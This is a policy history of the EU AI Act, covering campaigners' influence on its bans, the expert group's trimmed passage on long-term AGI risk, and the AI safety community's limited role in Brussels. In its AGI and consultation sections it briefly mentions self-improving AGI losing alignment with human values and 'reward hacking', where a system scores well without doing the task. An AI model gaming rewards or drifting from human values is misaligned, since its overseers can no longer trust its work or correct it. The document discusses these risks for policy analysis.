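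### What the campaigners changed

After the proposal appeared, EDRi assessed its own influence in *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses*. Campaigners benefit from claiming credit, but EDRi's assessment was fairly restrained. The network described "small steps" and complained that the proposal still concentrated on spreading AI.

Its main claim concerns the bans, and the documents support the sequence of events. In February 2020 the European Commission proposed no bans and promised only a public debate on whether anything could justify remote biometric identification in public places. Fourteen months later it proposed four bans. EDRi reports that several Commission staff, in public and in private, credited civil society with getting Article 5, which contains the bans, into the proposal. It also quotes a member of Commissioner Vestager's cabinet on the influence of NGOs: "I would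 not have imagined this a year ago". EDRi does not name these officials, and their remarks may have been partly courtesy.

Officials had other sources for the idea. The expert group had already asked for a ban on mass scoring, and the German Data Ethics Commission's pyramid had a ban at its top. The Data Ethics Commission also wanted measures against the "targeted exploitation of vulnerabilities", which resembles the proposal's ban on exploiting a group's age or disability. The European Commission had considered acting on biometric surveillance before it published the White Paper. CMS's *High-risk AI* notes that a leaked draft dealt with surveillance technology and the final version did not, and EDRi mentions that a reference to a moratorium disappeared. The campaigners probably did not invent this ban, but they made it much harder for officials to drop the subject a second time.

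Fairness advocates also got less than they wanted. Access Now and 61 other organisations had asked for an end to biometric mass surveillance, but Wendehorst considered the police rule "not really 'prohibited' but rather heavily regulated".

Public pressure came mainly through the Reclaim Your Face campaign, which used a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign. EDRi argued that by registering the petition the Commission had publicly acknowledged its power to act on biometric surveillance. That is correct, but it was a small concession, because the Commission registers any petition that meets the formal conditions and is not plainly outside its powers. EDRi also counted 116 members of the European Parliament who wrote in support of its demands for red lines, and 283 who backed the campaign in a key vote. It called the 283 "almost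 half" of the Parliament, but they were 40% of its 705 members. With this much support for the campaign, the Commission could expect trouble in the Parliament if it ignored the issue, but this does not establish what the drafters would have done without that pressure.

EDRi also claimed that officials had adopted its wording. One example, "access to and enjoyment of essential private services and public services and benefits", is specific and became the heading of an area in Annex III. Another, "persons or groups", is ordinary legal wording. The shared phrases suggest that officials read the submissions, but both sides may also have drawn on the same human rights documents. The claim would be stronger if EDRi had compared its earlier texts with the Commission's drafts.

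The public database is a more concrete case. In June 2020 Access Now and the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch called for public registers of the AI systems that public bodies use. Each entry would explain a system's purpose and logic and name its developer. Private companies would also have to register systems with significant effects. The European Commission's White Paper had proposed only records for authorities to inspect. The 2021 proposal did include a public database, but sellers of high-risk systems would fill it in. A citizen could look up a benefits-scoring product and still not learn whether the local welfare office used it, which is what the campaigners wanted the registers to show. EU law on medical devices had already provided for a product database, Eudamed, so officials did not need campaigners to suggest the format. EDRi itself said that the Commission had "partially answered"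 the call, which is a fair description.

### Bias duties and the list of uses

Researchers' influence is easier to trace in the rules on bias, where the European Commission's own papers connect fairness research with a legal duty. In its discussion of fundamental rights, the Commission cited Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face-analysis programs and a 2019 study of software that predicts reoffending among young people in Catalonia. It then suggested requiring training data that adequately reflect gender and ethnicity. Article 10 of the 2021 proposal required data to be representative and examined for bias.

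Others, however, wrote a rule to address the problem the researchers had shown. The expert group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 contained seven requirements, including human oversight, data governance and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". More than 350 organisations tested the accompanying checklist, and their feedback suggested that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission took account of the guidelines when it chose the duties for high-risk systems, and most of Articles 10 to 15 can be traced to them. Checks on data quality also fitted product law, which already dealt with defects in design.

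Advocates' influence on the list of high-risk uses is harder to find. Officials had written most of the list before the consultation on the White Paper opened. By February 2020 they had mentioned recruitment, biometric identification, migration, border control, the courts and social security, and they added education later. EDRi says that its work with affected groups had a concrete effect on predictive policing, but the proposal allows police to use predictive policing tools as high-risk systems, and EDRi does not specify in its account which wording changed.

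### Whose idea was each element?

The Commission's internal drafts and correspondence from 2020 and early 2021 would be the best evidence for these judgements. Without them, the judgements rest on published texts, their dates and what the participants said.

| Element | Where it came from | What advocates contributed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Product law, the expert group and the Data Ethics Commission | Access Now opposed them as the basis of the law | Strong, from documents on both sides; weaker on how directly officials copied the pyramid |
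| List of high-risk uses | Commission officials | Publicity for cases in hiring, policing and border control | Strong for the officials, weak for any particular entry by advocates |
| Bans | The expert group for scoring, the German pyramid for a ban tier, and rights groups for biometric surveillance | Pressure that probably put the bans into the 2021 text | Moderate: the timing fits, but the testimony is anonymous and comes through EDRi |
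| Bias duties | Fairness researchers for the problem, the expert group and officials for the rule | The studies that the Commission cited | Strong for the problem, moderate for the wording of Article 10 |
| Public database | Access Now and AlgorithmWatch for a register of systems in use; product law for a register of goods on sale | The demand for public disclosure | Moderate: officials adopted a different kind of register within a year |

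## Were catastrophic risks absent from early official discussion?

Officials did discuss catastrophic risk while they were writing the first AI policies. The White House considered it in 2016, the European Parliament in 2017 and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group in 2018 and 2019. In Washington, officials decided it should hardly affect current policy. In Brussels, successive drafters shortened the passages about it, and the Commission left catastrophic risk out of its 2021 proposal.

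### Washington and Brussels before the expert group

The Obama administration set out its position in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016 by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy. The council's committee on technology considered the fear that AI might become more intelligent than people and escape their control. It judged that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy, partly because it agreed with experts in private companies that general AI, which would match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, was at least decades away.

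The committee also argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and to fund research on more advanced systems. The argument works well for research funding and for monitoring progress, which are useful either way, but less well for legislation, because a law that makes the seller of a hiring tool check its data for bias gives regulators no power over a laboratory that trains a system it cannot control.

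The European Parliament came closer to treating loss of control as a subject for law. In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robots, mainly to settle who should pay when a robot causes harm. Her draft warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and that, without preparation, this could threaten people's control over their own creation and perhaps the survival of the species. Members softened the warning before adopting the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, in February 2017. The adopted text kept only the prospect that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Parliament also called for people to keep control over intelligent machines at all times, and asked the Commission to propose legislation.

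The Commission declined to take up "speculative" issues in a reply to the Parliament, preferring to "address concrete problems we are facing today", as Maria Hedlund (2022) quotes in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*. At a workshop that the Commission organised in 2018, several national governments asked for a discussion of "realistic" scenarios and complained that debates about dystopian uses were holding back beneficial AI. Their example was killer robots, which several countries were already developing, so they were probably even less willing to discuss more distant dangers. They do not seem to have mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), the EU documents' term for general AI.

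The philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz lectured at the European Parliament in October 2017. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, he recalls that the Parliament published the lecture's text in a collection called *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* A few months later he joined the Commission's new expert group, where he represented Europe's universities.

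### The expert group

The Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines, then recommendations on policy and investment. Its 52 members included 23 people from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted only four experts in ethics and, including lobby associations, 26 industry representatives. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and was also represented through the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. Access Now complained that the Commission had appointed a majority of business representatives, though by Klöver and Fanta's count they held exactly half of the seats.

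The number of members who held a view mattered less than it would have in a committee that decided by vote. According to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus proved impossible. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so she saw its work from the inside, but she also had an interest in presenting it as a success.

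The group had six months from its first meeting to produce a draft, and part of it came from earlier work by some of the group's members. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum had co-written the AI4People framework (2018), which condensed 47 existing principles into five: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. Its sources included the principles from the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference, which called for strict controls on self-improving AI. Little of that concern remained in the five principles. Under "do no harm", the group's draft discussed discrimination, manipulation, political polarisation and damage to the environment, but did not mention machines that people might be unable to control.

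The subject returned in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018. Its list of "critical concerns" covered identification without consent, AI that hides its identity, mass scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons, and ended with section 5.5, "Potential longer-term concerns".

### What section 5.5 contained

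The experts began by calling the section "highly controversial", saying they had not agreed on how concerning these matters were, and asking the public for views. They conceded that all AI at the time was specialised and depended on skilled people to specify its goals. But they also identified three longer-term dangers that they considered unlikely on the evidence they had, though potentially very harmful.

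Artificial consciousness was one of these. Building systems with subjective experience might create large amounts of suffering, and some of the systems might need rights. The draft noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan already aimed to build such systems. Another concern was artificial moral agents, systems that make their own moral judgements and act on them. These could undermine human responsibility.

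The remaining danger was AGI that improves itself without supervision. The experts repeated a standard argument of the AI safety community, that such a system could develop a more powerful successor, which could develop another. Even if the original designers had carefully built in human values, later generations might not inherit them unchanged, so the system "might lose alignment with human values", in the draft's words. The experts added in the same footnote that the argument did not yet apply to existing systems, including those that learn gradually from experience.

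The draft did not mention human extinction. The experts reasoned that anyone assessing risk should consider how bad an outcome could be as well as how probable it is. They therefore wanted to keep the three dangers in view and "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty about them. The Commission's 2021 test depended on how soon a risk would appear, so it did not allow for this reasoning, although both approaches could be called "risk-based".

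Grouping AGI with consciousness and moral agency may have weakened the section. Each danger needed its own argument, and a reader who found conscious machines absurd could easily dismiss the rest. A section on AGI alone would have been easier to defend because, as Smuha pointed out, several laboratories were openly trying to build it.

### How the final text changed

The public consultation ended on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The comments did not help the experts to agree. Smuha reported that commenters were most clearly split over AGI and moral agents, and that this split resembled the one inside the expert group. Some commenters thought the whole draft was too negative about AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, worried that a negative tone would discourage European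 students from careers in AI, and did not want the guidelines to encourage "alarmists". CSER, a Cambridge centre, could have supported the other side, but its summary of its *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (2019) lists proposals on cybersecurity, openness in research, a culture of responsibility, and technical and policy solutions, with nothing on AGI.

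Smuha recalled that the group argued about AGI and moral agents until "the last hour of the last meeting" before it adopted the guidelines. That meeting took place on 18 and 19 March. Most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed over whether AGI and moral agents belonged among those risks.

The Commission published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The table compares them with the draft.

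| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A paragraph, with a footnote explaining each danger | A shorter paragraph, with one footnote listing examples |
| Status of the dangers | "Speculative" and perhaps very improbable, but potentially very harmful | Concerns that "can be hypothesized" |
| AGI | An example in the main text | An example in the footnote, where "some" consider it a long-term concern and "many others" think it unrealistic |
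| Loss of alignment with human values | Explained in a footnote | Absent |
| Recommended response | Keep the dangers in view and invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in view and assess them regularly |

The final text kept the section's heading and a short paragraph, so Klöver and Fanta overstated the change when they reported that the section had "disappeared completely" apart from a hint in a footnote. They were right about the substance, because the final text no longer explained why anyone thought AGI might be dangerous.

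### Who wanted the passage out?

Klöver and Fanta's explanation is that Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in the document. If this is right, the decisive pressure came from two of the few members with expertise in ethics, who had both helped write the framework behind the group's principles. Losing them shortly before publication would have embarrassed the group and the Commission. The journalists interviewed Metzinger and other members, but they did not quote Dignum or Floridi or name their source for the threat. Their article is also inaccurate about the final text, which is another reason for some caution.

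A month after the guidelines appeared, Floridi defended them in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, citing a newspaper article by Metzinger among the criticisms he was answering. He replied to the complaints that the guidelines were not binding and were too general, but did not discuss long-term risk or any threat to withdraw. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, he had called truly intelligent machines utterly implausible and dismissed the worry about them as an irresponsible distraction from real evils. That view would explain an objection to section 5.5, though it does not prove that he made the threat. Dignum's reasons are harder to establish, because the press report gives none beyond the remark that the passage "went too far" for some members.

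Metzinger published his account in the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel on the day the guidelines came out, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces parts of it. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and wrote that they ignored long-term risks, though he also thought they were the best in the world on the subject. He conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios in section 5.5 were very unlikely but insisted that the group should not ignore them.

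Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, supported Metzinger from outside the group. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) reported that he and Metzinger had worked together on text for the guidelines late in the process, and that none of it reached the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed. This confirms that someone was still trying to strengthen the guidelines at that stage, but it adds little about who resisted, since Häggström was not present at the group's discussions.

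Both men blamed industry for what happened to the guidelines, and the evidence supports them on one point, the removal of the term "red lines". The group had first commissioned Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up these red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit. They proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI that operates in disguise. Metzinger said industry members pushed to remove the term. Ursula Pachl, a group member from the consumer organisation BEUC, gave the same account and named the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* confirms that an earlier leaked draft used "Red Lines" and that the draft published in December used "critical concerns" instead.

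The red lines were removed before December 2018, and section 5.5 was shortened after it. The two passages also had different opponents. Smuha wrote that when the group discussed AGI, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Company representatives may have been glad to see section 5.5 shrink, but her account fits better with the report that two academics led the opposition to it than with a simple story in which industry outvoted the philosophers.

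All 52 members, including Metzinger, signed the guidelines, and none used the right to dissent. Metzinger could have attached the argument about AGI to the official document as a minority opinion, but he took it to a newspaper instead.

### Did politicians phase AGI out?

Hedlund, a political scientist at Lund University, offers a different explanation, based on the main public documents of the EU's AI policy process from the Parliament's work in 2016 to the Commission's proposal of 2021. She picked out the relevant passages and read them closely to see which risks they covered and whom they made responsible for preventing harm. Her three cases were building ethics into the design of systems, AGI, and economic competition.

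She concluded that AGI "never really was an issue" and that the process "gradually phased out" the subject, primarily through the influence of political actors. Her main evidence is the sequence of documents. The Commission rejected speculative issues in 2017, member states asked for realistic scenarios in 2018, the experts toned down their draft in 2019, and the Commission then left the subject out of its White Paper and legislative proposal. She suggested that politicians prefer problems they can influence within their terms of office, and compared the neglect of AGI with the late response to climate change.

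Hedlund's reading of the sequence is persuasive, but her method can't show why each change happened, because public documents contain little about who objected in a meeting. She is also more cautious in her analysis than in her conclusion. In the analysis she writes that political considerations "not unlikely" played a role, and adds that industry was well represented and may have preferred to discuss technology it was already working on. The expert group met national representatives on 22 January 2019 to hear their feedback while it was revising the draft, but Smuha does not report whether the representatives raised section 5.5.

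The press account and Hedlund's can both be right, because they explain different steps. Members of the expert group cut the passage down in early 2019, and the strongest evidence suggests that academics did it. Commission officials then chose what to carry over into law. They had shown two years earlier that they didn't want to regulate based on distant possibilities, and they could leave AGI out without the experts' approval.

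The experts had little control over that later step. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (2020), Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission had written its White Paper without any direct input from the group, and that members had to read about it in the press. They called the few ethicists in the group "nothing but a fig leaf". Their list of omissions included autonomous weapons and the training of ethicists but not AGI, so by April 2020 even the main defender of section 5.5 was arguing about other issues.

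Autonomous weapons remained among the critical concerns in the final guidelines, and the Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 for talks on an international ban. But the White Paper did not address them, and the 2021 proposal excluded military AI. Defence is mostly a national responsibility in the EU, so this omission was easier to justify than the omission of AGI. Even so, it suggests that a full-length section 5.5 would not have been enough to put loss of control into the law. Facial recognition had also been among the lost red lines, but it had campaigners behind it.

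Hedlund thought the omission was hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of its 2021 proposal as "future-proof". She argued that decision-makers have a moral obligation to address improbable risks when the stakes are extreme, but acknowledged that the remedy was not obvious. Governments could ban AGI development, but it would be hard to check that everyone obeyed. They could pay for safe development, but other developers could go ahead without the money or the precautions. This difficulty may help explain the Commission's reluctance. In 2019 few people had a worked-out legal proposal for AGI, whereas a duty to examine hiring data for bias was fairly easy to draft.

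### A different answer in London

The British government gave the most direct acknowledgement of catastrophic risk in this period. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, five months after the Commission's proposal, it wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI and the unforeseeable changes it could bring. A non-aligned system pursues goals that conflict with human values, the problem the expert group had described in its lost footnote.

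Ministers made modest commitments. The Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate an assessment of long-term safety and risk across departments, and the government promised to monitor AI progress more precisely. Officials would also work with the defence and security services and leading researchers on how public bodies could reduce catastrophic risks. In 2016 the American committee had also wanted officials to monitor AI and fund research. The two governments differed mainly in how they described the danger, which the Americans gave reasons to set aside and the British accepted as a matter for government.

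The British strategy put no legal duties on companies, and the government left its decisions on how to regulate AI to a later white paper. Acknowledging the risk in a ten-year plan was also much easier than writing duties about it into law. The strategy shows that a European government could take the risk seriously in 2021, before ChatGPT, but it is less helpful on the harder question of what a legislator should have written.

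## Where was the AI safety community while the law was being drafted?

Only a handful of people from the AI safety community worked on EU legislation before 2021. Some influential members had decided it was too early to ask for laws, and others thought Europe would matter little to the future of AI. But researchers at Cambridge and Oxford answered the Commission's 2020 consultation and pointed out a gap concerning general-purpose systems, which the 2021 proposal left open.

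Members of the AI safety community argued about this mostly among themselves, often on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and many of its supporters consider catastrophic risk from AI a top priority. The forum posts are better evidence of people's motives than later recollections would be, but they come from a small number of researchers and funders.

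### Reasons for waiting

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) made an early case for waiting. Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reported a "wide consensus" that, apart from a few safe recommendations, members of the AI safety community should not propose concrete policy prematurely. He did not know, for example, whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He also argued that mistakes would be hard to undo, because a group that has just lobbied for a law cannot easily ask for its opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

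Flynn thought the community could safely ask governments to do only three or four things: fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, pay for joint research projects in neutral countries. He had heard thoughtful people suggest that government regulation might be bad and weaker cybersecurity good. He found these ideas counter-intuitive, but they made him doubt that ordinary political instincts applied. He advised people to build careers in influential positions so that they could act quickly once the strategy was clear. He later marked the post "No longer endorsed".

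A reader who claimed inside knowledge of Washington commented on the post that path dependence was also a reason to start early. If first choices are hard to reverse, the reader argued, holding back would leave them to people who care less about safety and give those people the contacts and reputation that make officials listen later. The reader thought it would help to introduce officials to AI as a safety problem before they came to see it as a military advantage. Reversible mistakes would also do less harm if made early, while the stakes were low.

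The reader was right that AI policy would not wait, since the Commission proposed its law less than four years later. Flynn's position also depended on research soon showing what to ask for, and that did not happen. In July 2021, three months after the proposal, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021) reported "very little consensus" on which policy goals would do more good than harm. Luke Muehlhauser led the AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, an American funder that supported much of the field, and had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people. They disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and he thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier.

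Muehlhauser had described this problem as "sign uncertainty" in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), meaning that a funder might not know whether achieving a goal would be good or bad for society in the long run. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of preventing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of causing 100. Its expected benefit is 60 minus 40, or 20 units, a fifth of what it would be if the funder were certain the law would help. At even odds, the expected benefit is zero, however little the campaign costs.

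One of his examples was whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce or increase catastrophic risks. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, from the funder now called Coefficient Giving, quotes the question to show how uncertain the funder was at the time. Sceptics feared, for example, that European rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, because American companies earn more of their revenue in Europe. A less careful developer might then build AGI first. This argument is strongest if controlling AGI turns out to be easy, so that the main question is who gets it.

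Other members feared publicity. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that raising the profile of the risks could lead to inaccurate media coverage and so to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". He believed that efforts to raise their profile had already distorted the coverage to some degree.

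*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* (2022) lists arguments that the forum contributor who compiled them said had affected career and funding decisions. One was that a clear explanation of AGI might persuade politicians to race to build it. Another was that once safety became a political topic, interested parties would pay for research meant to win the debate, as they had on smoking and climate change.

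The contributor noted that each fear depended on an assumption. Politicians would learn more about AGI only if advocates had to discuss it openly, and AGI safety would become a political dispute only if advocates treated it as a separate topic. Advocates could avoid doing either by asking for general rules on testing or record-keeping, but officials would then not be told the main reason for the requests.

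Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, later defended restraint in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), citing the campaigns that followed ChatGPT. He argued that advocates had lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current risk from AI-assisted pathogens, which they had warned about, was limited. He also thought that by helping to save the whole AI Act, safety advocates had become associated with a coalition that industry and right-wing parties disliked. His argument supports the old fear of politicisation, but he was judging public campaigns for binding rules. Technical advice to the Commission in 2019 or 2020 would have carried much less of that risk. Leicht also accepted that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, with no smaller incidents to warn people first.

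### Doubts about Europe

Even members who wanted to influence policy had reasons to ignore Brussels. In *How Europe might matter for AI governance* (2019), Stefan Torges observed that the community had focused mainly on the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies were. Torges worked for the Effective Altruism Foundation, whose staff came mainly from Europe, but he still found the general reasons for working on European policy "fairly weak". The best reason he could give was personal fit, since many US government jobs are closed to foreigners. He admitted that nobody he had consulted knew a lot about European governance. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* (2020), an anonymous guide, was intended to correct a bias in the movement's career advice, most of which still concerned the United States.

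Sceptics could point out that only 10 of 74 known AGI projects were in the EU, and that those ten were far from the best funded. The EU also had little say over military research, where someone might build AGI first. A new law would also matter little if AGI arrived within about five years, before the law had changed the industry, or after more than 40, when the law's influence would probably have faded.

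The main reply was the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad. Companies may apply EU rules everywhere because one set of procedures is simpler than several, and foreign governments may copy the law. Torges gave the GDPR as an example of both. California and apparently China had drawn on it for their own privacy laws. If AI rules spread in the same way, an EU law could affect American AI labs.

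The Brussels effect would spread a bad law as readily as a good one, which gave people like Flynn another reason to be careful about what they asked for. But once the Commission had announced that it would legislate, staying away could not prevent a bad law from spreading, and taking part offered some chance of improving it.

### What Cambridge and Oxford asked for

Before the White Paper, CSER in Cambridge commented on the EU expert group's draft guidelines in *Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Avin and Belfield, 2019).

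Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sent a much longer submission, *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, on 15 June 2020. The six researchers worked in Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen. They mainly asked the Commission to keep its plan for independent testing centres to check high-risk systems before sale, and "not water it down". They argued that developers are often not experts in the risks their systems could cause, and cited Volkswagen and Boeing as failures of self-assessment. They mentioned advanced systems that are "difficult to understand and control", but only in a long list of concerns that also included discriminatory hiring, surveillance and insecure work.

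They also wanted companies to record the computing power they used to build and test a system. If a company has more computing power than its declared projects need, an auditor can ask what the rest is for. They suggested that companies also log incidents, including "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as its designers intended. Their most far-sighted request was that companies selling "multi-purpose AI components" to other companies should meet the same requirements as those building high-risk products. They argued that the component might be the part that needs testing.

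Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI supported the risk-based approach in its submission, *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but objected to the Commission's definition of high risk. The definition covered uses where significant risks were "likely to arise", which could leave out catastrophes because they are usually unlikely. The centre wanted the Commission to multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, as risk assessors normally do. For example, an AI system in a nuclear power plant might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 50,000 people. Its expected toll would be five deaths a year, higher than that of a machine that kills one person every year, even though only the machine's harm is "likely".

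The centre also warned that systems with general capabilities might escape regulation, because the Commission's test assumed that each application belonged to one sector. In a footnote it cited GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper weeks earlier. The same weakness left the text model without duties in the 2021 proposal.

| Subject | Belfield and colleagues | Centre for the Governance of AI | Commission's 2021 proposal |
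|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before sale | By independent centres | Independent | Self-assessment for most listed uses |
| General-purpose systems | Same duties for suppliers of components | Clarify how the rules apply | No specific duties |
| Unlikely but severe harm | Consider risks to society as a whole | Define risk by probability and severity | Severity counts when officials add uses to the list |
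| Scale of use | More scrutiny for systems that affect millions | The same | Number of people affected counts when officials add uses |
| Computing power | Keep records | No request | One item in the technical documentation |
| Incidents | Keep records, perhaps for a shared database | Consider a shared database | Providers report serious incidents to authorities |

The Commission rejected or ignored the requests that would have mattered most for advanced AI. It adopted some smaller ones, such as recording computing power, though these researchers may not have been the reason. They had some access to officials. In their later feedback on the 2021 proposal, researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its partner institutes mentioned "many useful discussions with the Commission" and a presentation at its 2020 AI Alliance Assembly.

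The two centres were closer to the Commission than to the rights groups on the basic design of the law. In *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the Open Society European Policy Institute, the Brussels office of a large human rights funder, recalled that it had opposed regulating only "high risk" uses. Access Now had opposed this too. The safety researchers thought it was sensible to start with high-risk uses and that the law's scope could expand later. A law covering every system, as the rights groups wanted, would probably have done more to address the researchers' worry about general-purpose AI than the approach they endorsed.

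### People and money

The expert group's 52 members also included Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and co-founded two of the AI safety community's best-known organisations, CSER and the Future of Life Institute. The group worked by consensus, so he could not have kept its passage on long-term risks intact by himself. Charlotte Stix helped to coordinate the group for a time, so she saw the process closely, but she was not a member. The links between these insiders and the wider community seem to have been loose. A reader responding to Torges suggested that some of the experts "may be approachable", apparently unaware that Tallinn was one of them.

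More people and money went to the English-speaking countries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank founded at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019, studied AI and national security. Flynn became a research fellow there, according to the Brookings profile *Carrick Flynn*. After an initial grant in May 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,537,600 over two years for the Centre for the Governance of AI, to pay for research and train newcomers to the field. According to the list of arguments about EU work, effective altruists filled about five full-time posts in EU AI policy in early 2022, and the movement's funders had made no significant investment in the subject.

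Lack of money does not explain this. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that he had struggled to find enough good projects to spend his budget on as quickly as he wanted. He blamed a shortage of suitable people and uncertainty about which goals to support.

The digital-rights side could draw on far more organisations. In January 2021, for example, EDRi and 61 other organisations asked the Commission for red lines on AI, including on biometric mass surveillance. That figure counts organisations, many of which also worked on other causes, so it cannot be compared directly with five full-time posts. But it does show how many groups a rights campaigner could call on to write to the Commission or the Parliament. Even after the proposal appeared, *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care about it?* (2021) reported finding no post on the forum that explained the law.

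The Future of Life Institute began work in Brussels in May 2021, a month after the Commission published its proposal. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Brakel and Uuk (2022) described themselves as the whole EU team and advertised for a third person. Mark Brakel had been a Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk had done research for the Commission on trustworthy AI. Their priorities were a treaty on autonomous weapons and a stronger AI Act, including rules for general-purpose AI. They chose the Act because it was the first AI law from a major regulator and could influence others. The institute had also announced a multi-year €20 million grant programme to reduce existential risk, so it too had more money than staff for EU policy.

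The Future of Life Institute cooperated with the rights groups, backing a joint statement on the AI Act that EDRi and other organisations published in November 2021. Its staff said the statement covered many concerns about bias, discrimination and fairness. They thought the safety and fairness communities had compatible aims despite "online polarisation", because bias in a general-purpose model can pass into every product that other companies build on it. A rule requiring the model's maker to test for bias would therefore suit both.

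When asked how fairness advocates had responded, the team said that many people in Brussels were not aware of long-term risks but that it had "generally found people to be receptive". The team was recruiting at the time, so it had reason to sound encouraging. It also said that many EU academics and policymakers probably did not yet think it reasonable to focus on AI's longer-term effects. It thought the main obstacles were the small number of people working on these issues and a lack of practical policy research concerned with the long term.

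## How did general-purpose models get into the Act?

The Commission's 2021 proposal put no duties on a company that sold a general text model without declaring a high-risk use for it. National governments and the European Parliament changed this in stages. The Council's first draft, in November 2021, exempted general-purpose systems, and by December 2023 negotiators had agreed on duties for the companies that make the models. The Council had already been redrafting these rules for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although people often credit ChatGPT with the change.

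The presidency of the Council passes to a different national government every six months. That government chairs the meetings, proposes compromises and writes the drafts. The table shows what each version of the Act would have meant for a company that makes a general text model.

| Date | Version | Effect on the model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No duties unless it declares a high-risk use |
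| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency | An express exemption on the same terms |
| May 2022 | French presidency | Most high-risk requirements if customers could put the model to a high-risk use, unless the maker rules such uses out |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Some high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for "foundation models", whatever their use |
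| December 2023 | Political agreement | Basic duties for general-purpose models, and heavier ones for those with systemic risk |

### Warnings in August 2021

The Commission asked for comments on its proposal in the summer of 2021. The Future of Life Institute replied with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August. The institute predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3". It wanted companies to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, not only the purposes they chose to state.

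The institute's main evidence came from fairness research. According to a student's summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*, the institute pointed out that GPT-3 often produced sentences linking Muslims to shootings, bombs and murder. It also argued that AI can damage a society while barely harming any individual, as when campaigns aim election messages at small groups of voters. Like digital-rights groups, the institute wanted people affected by AI decisions to have a right to take legal action.

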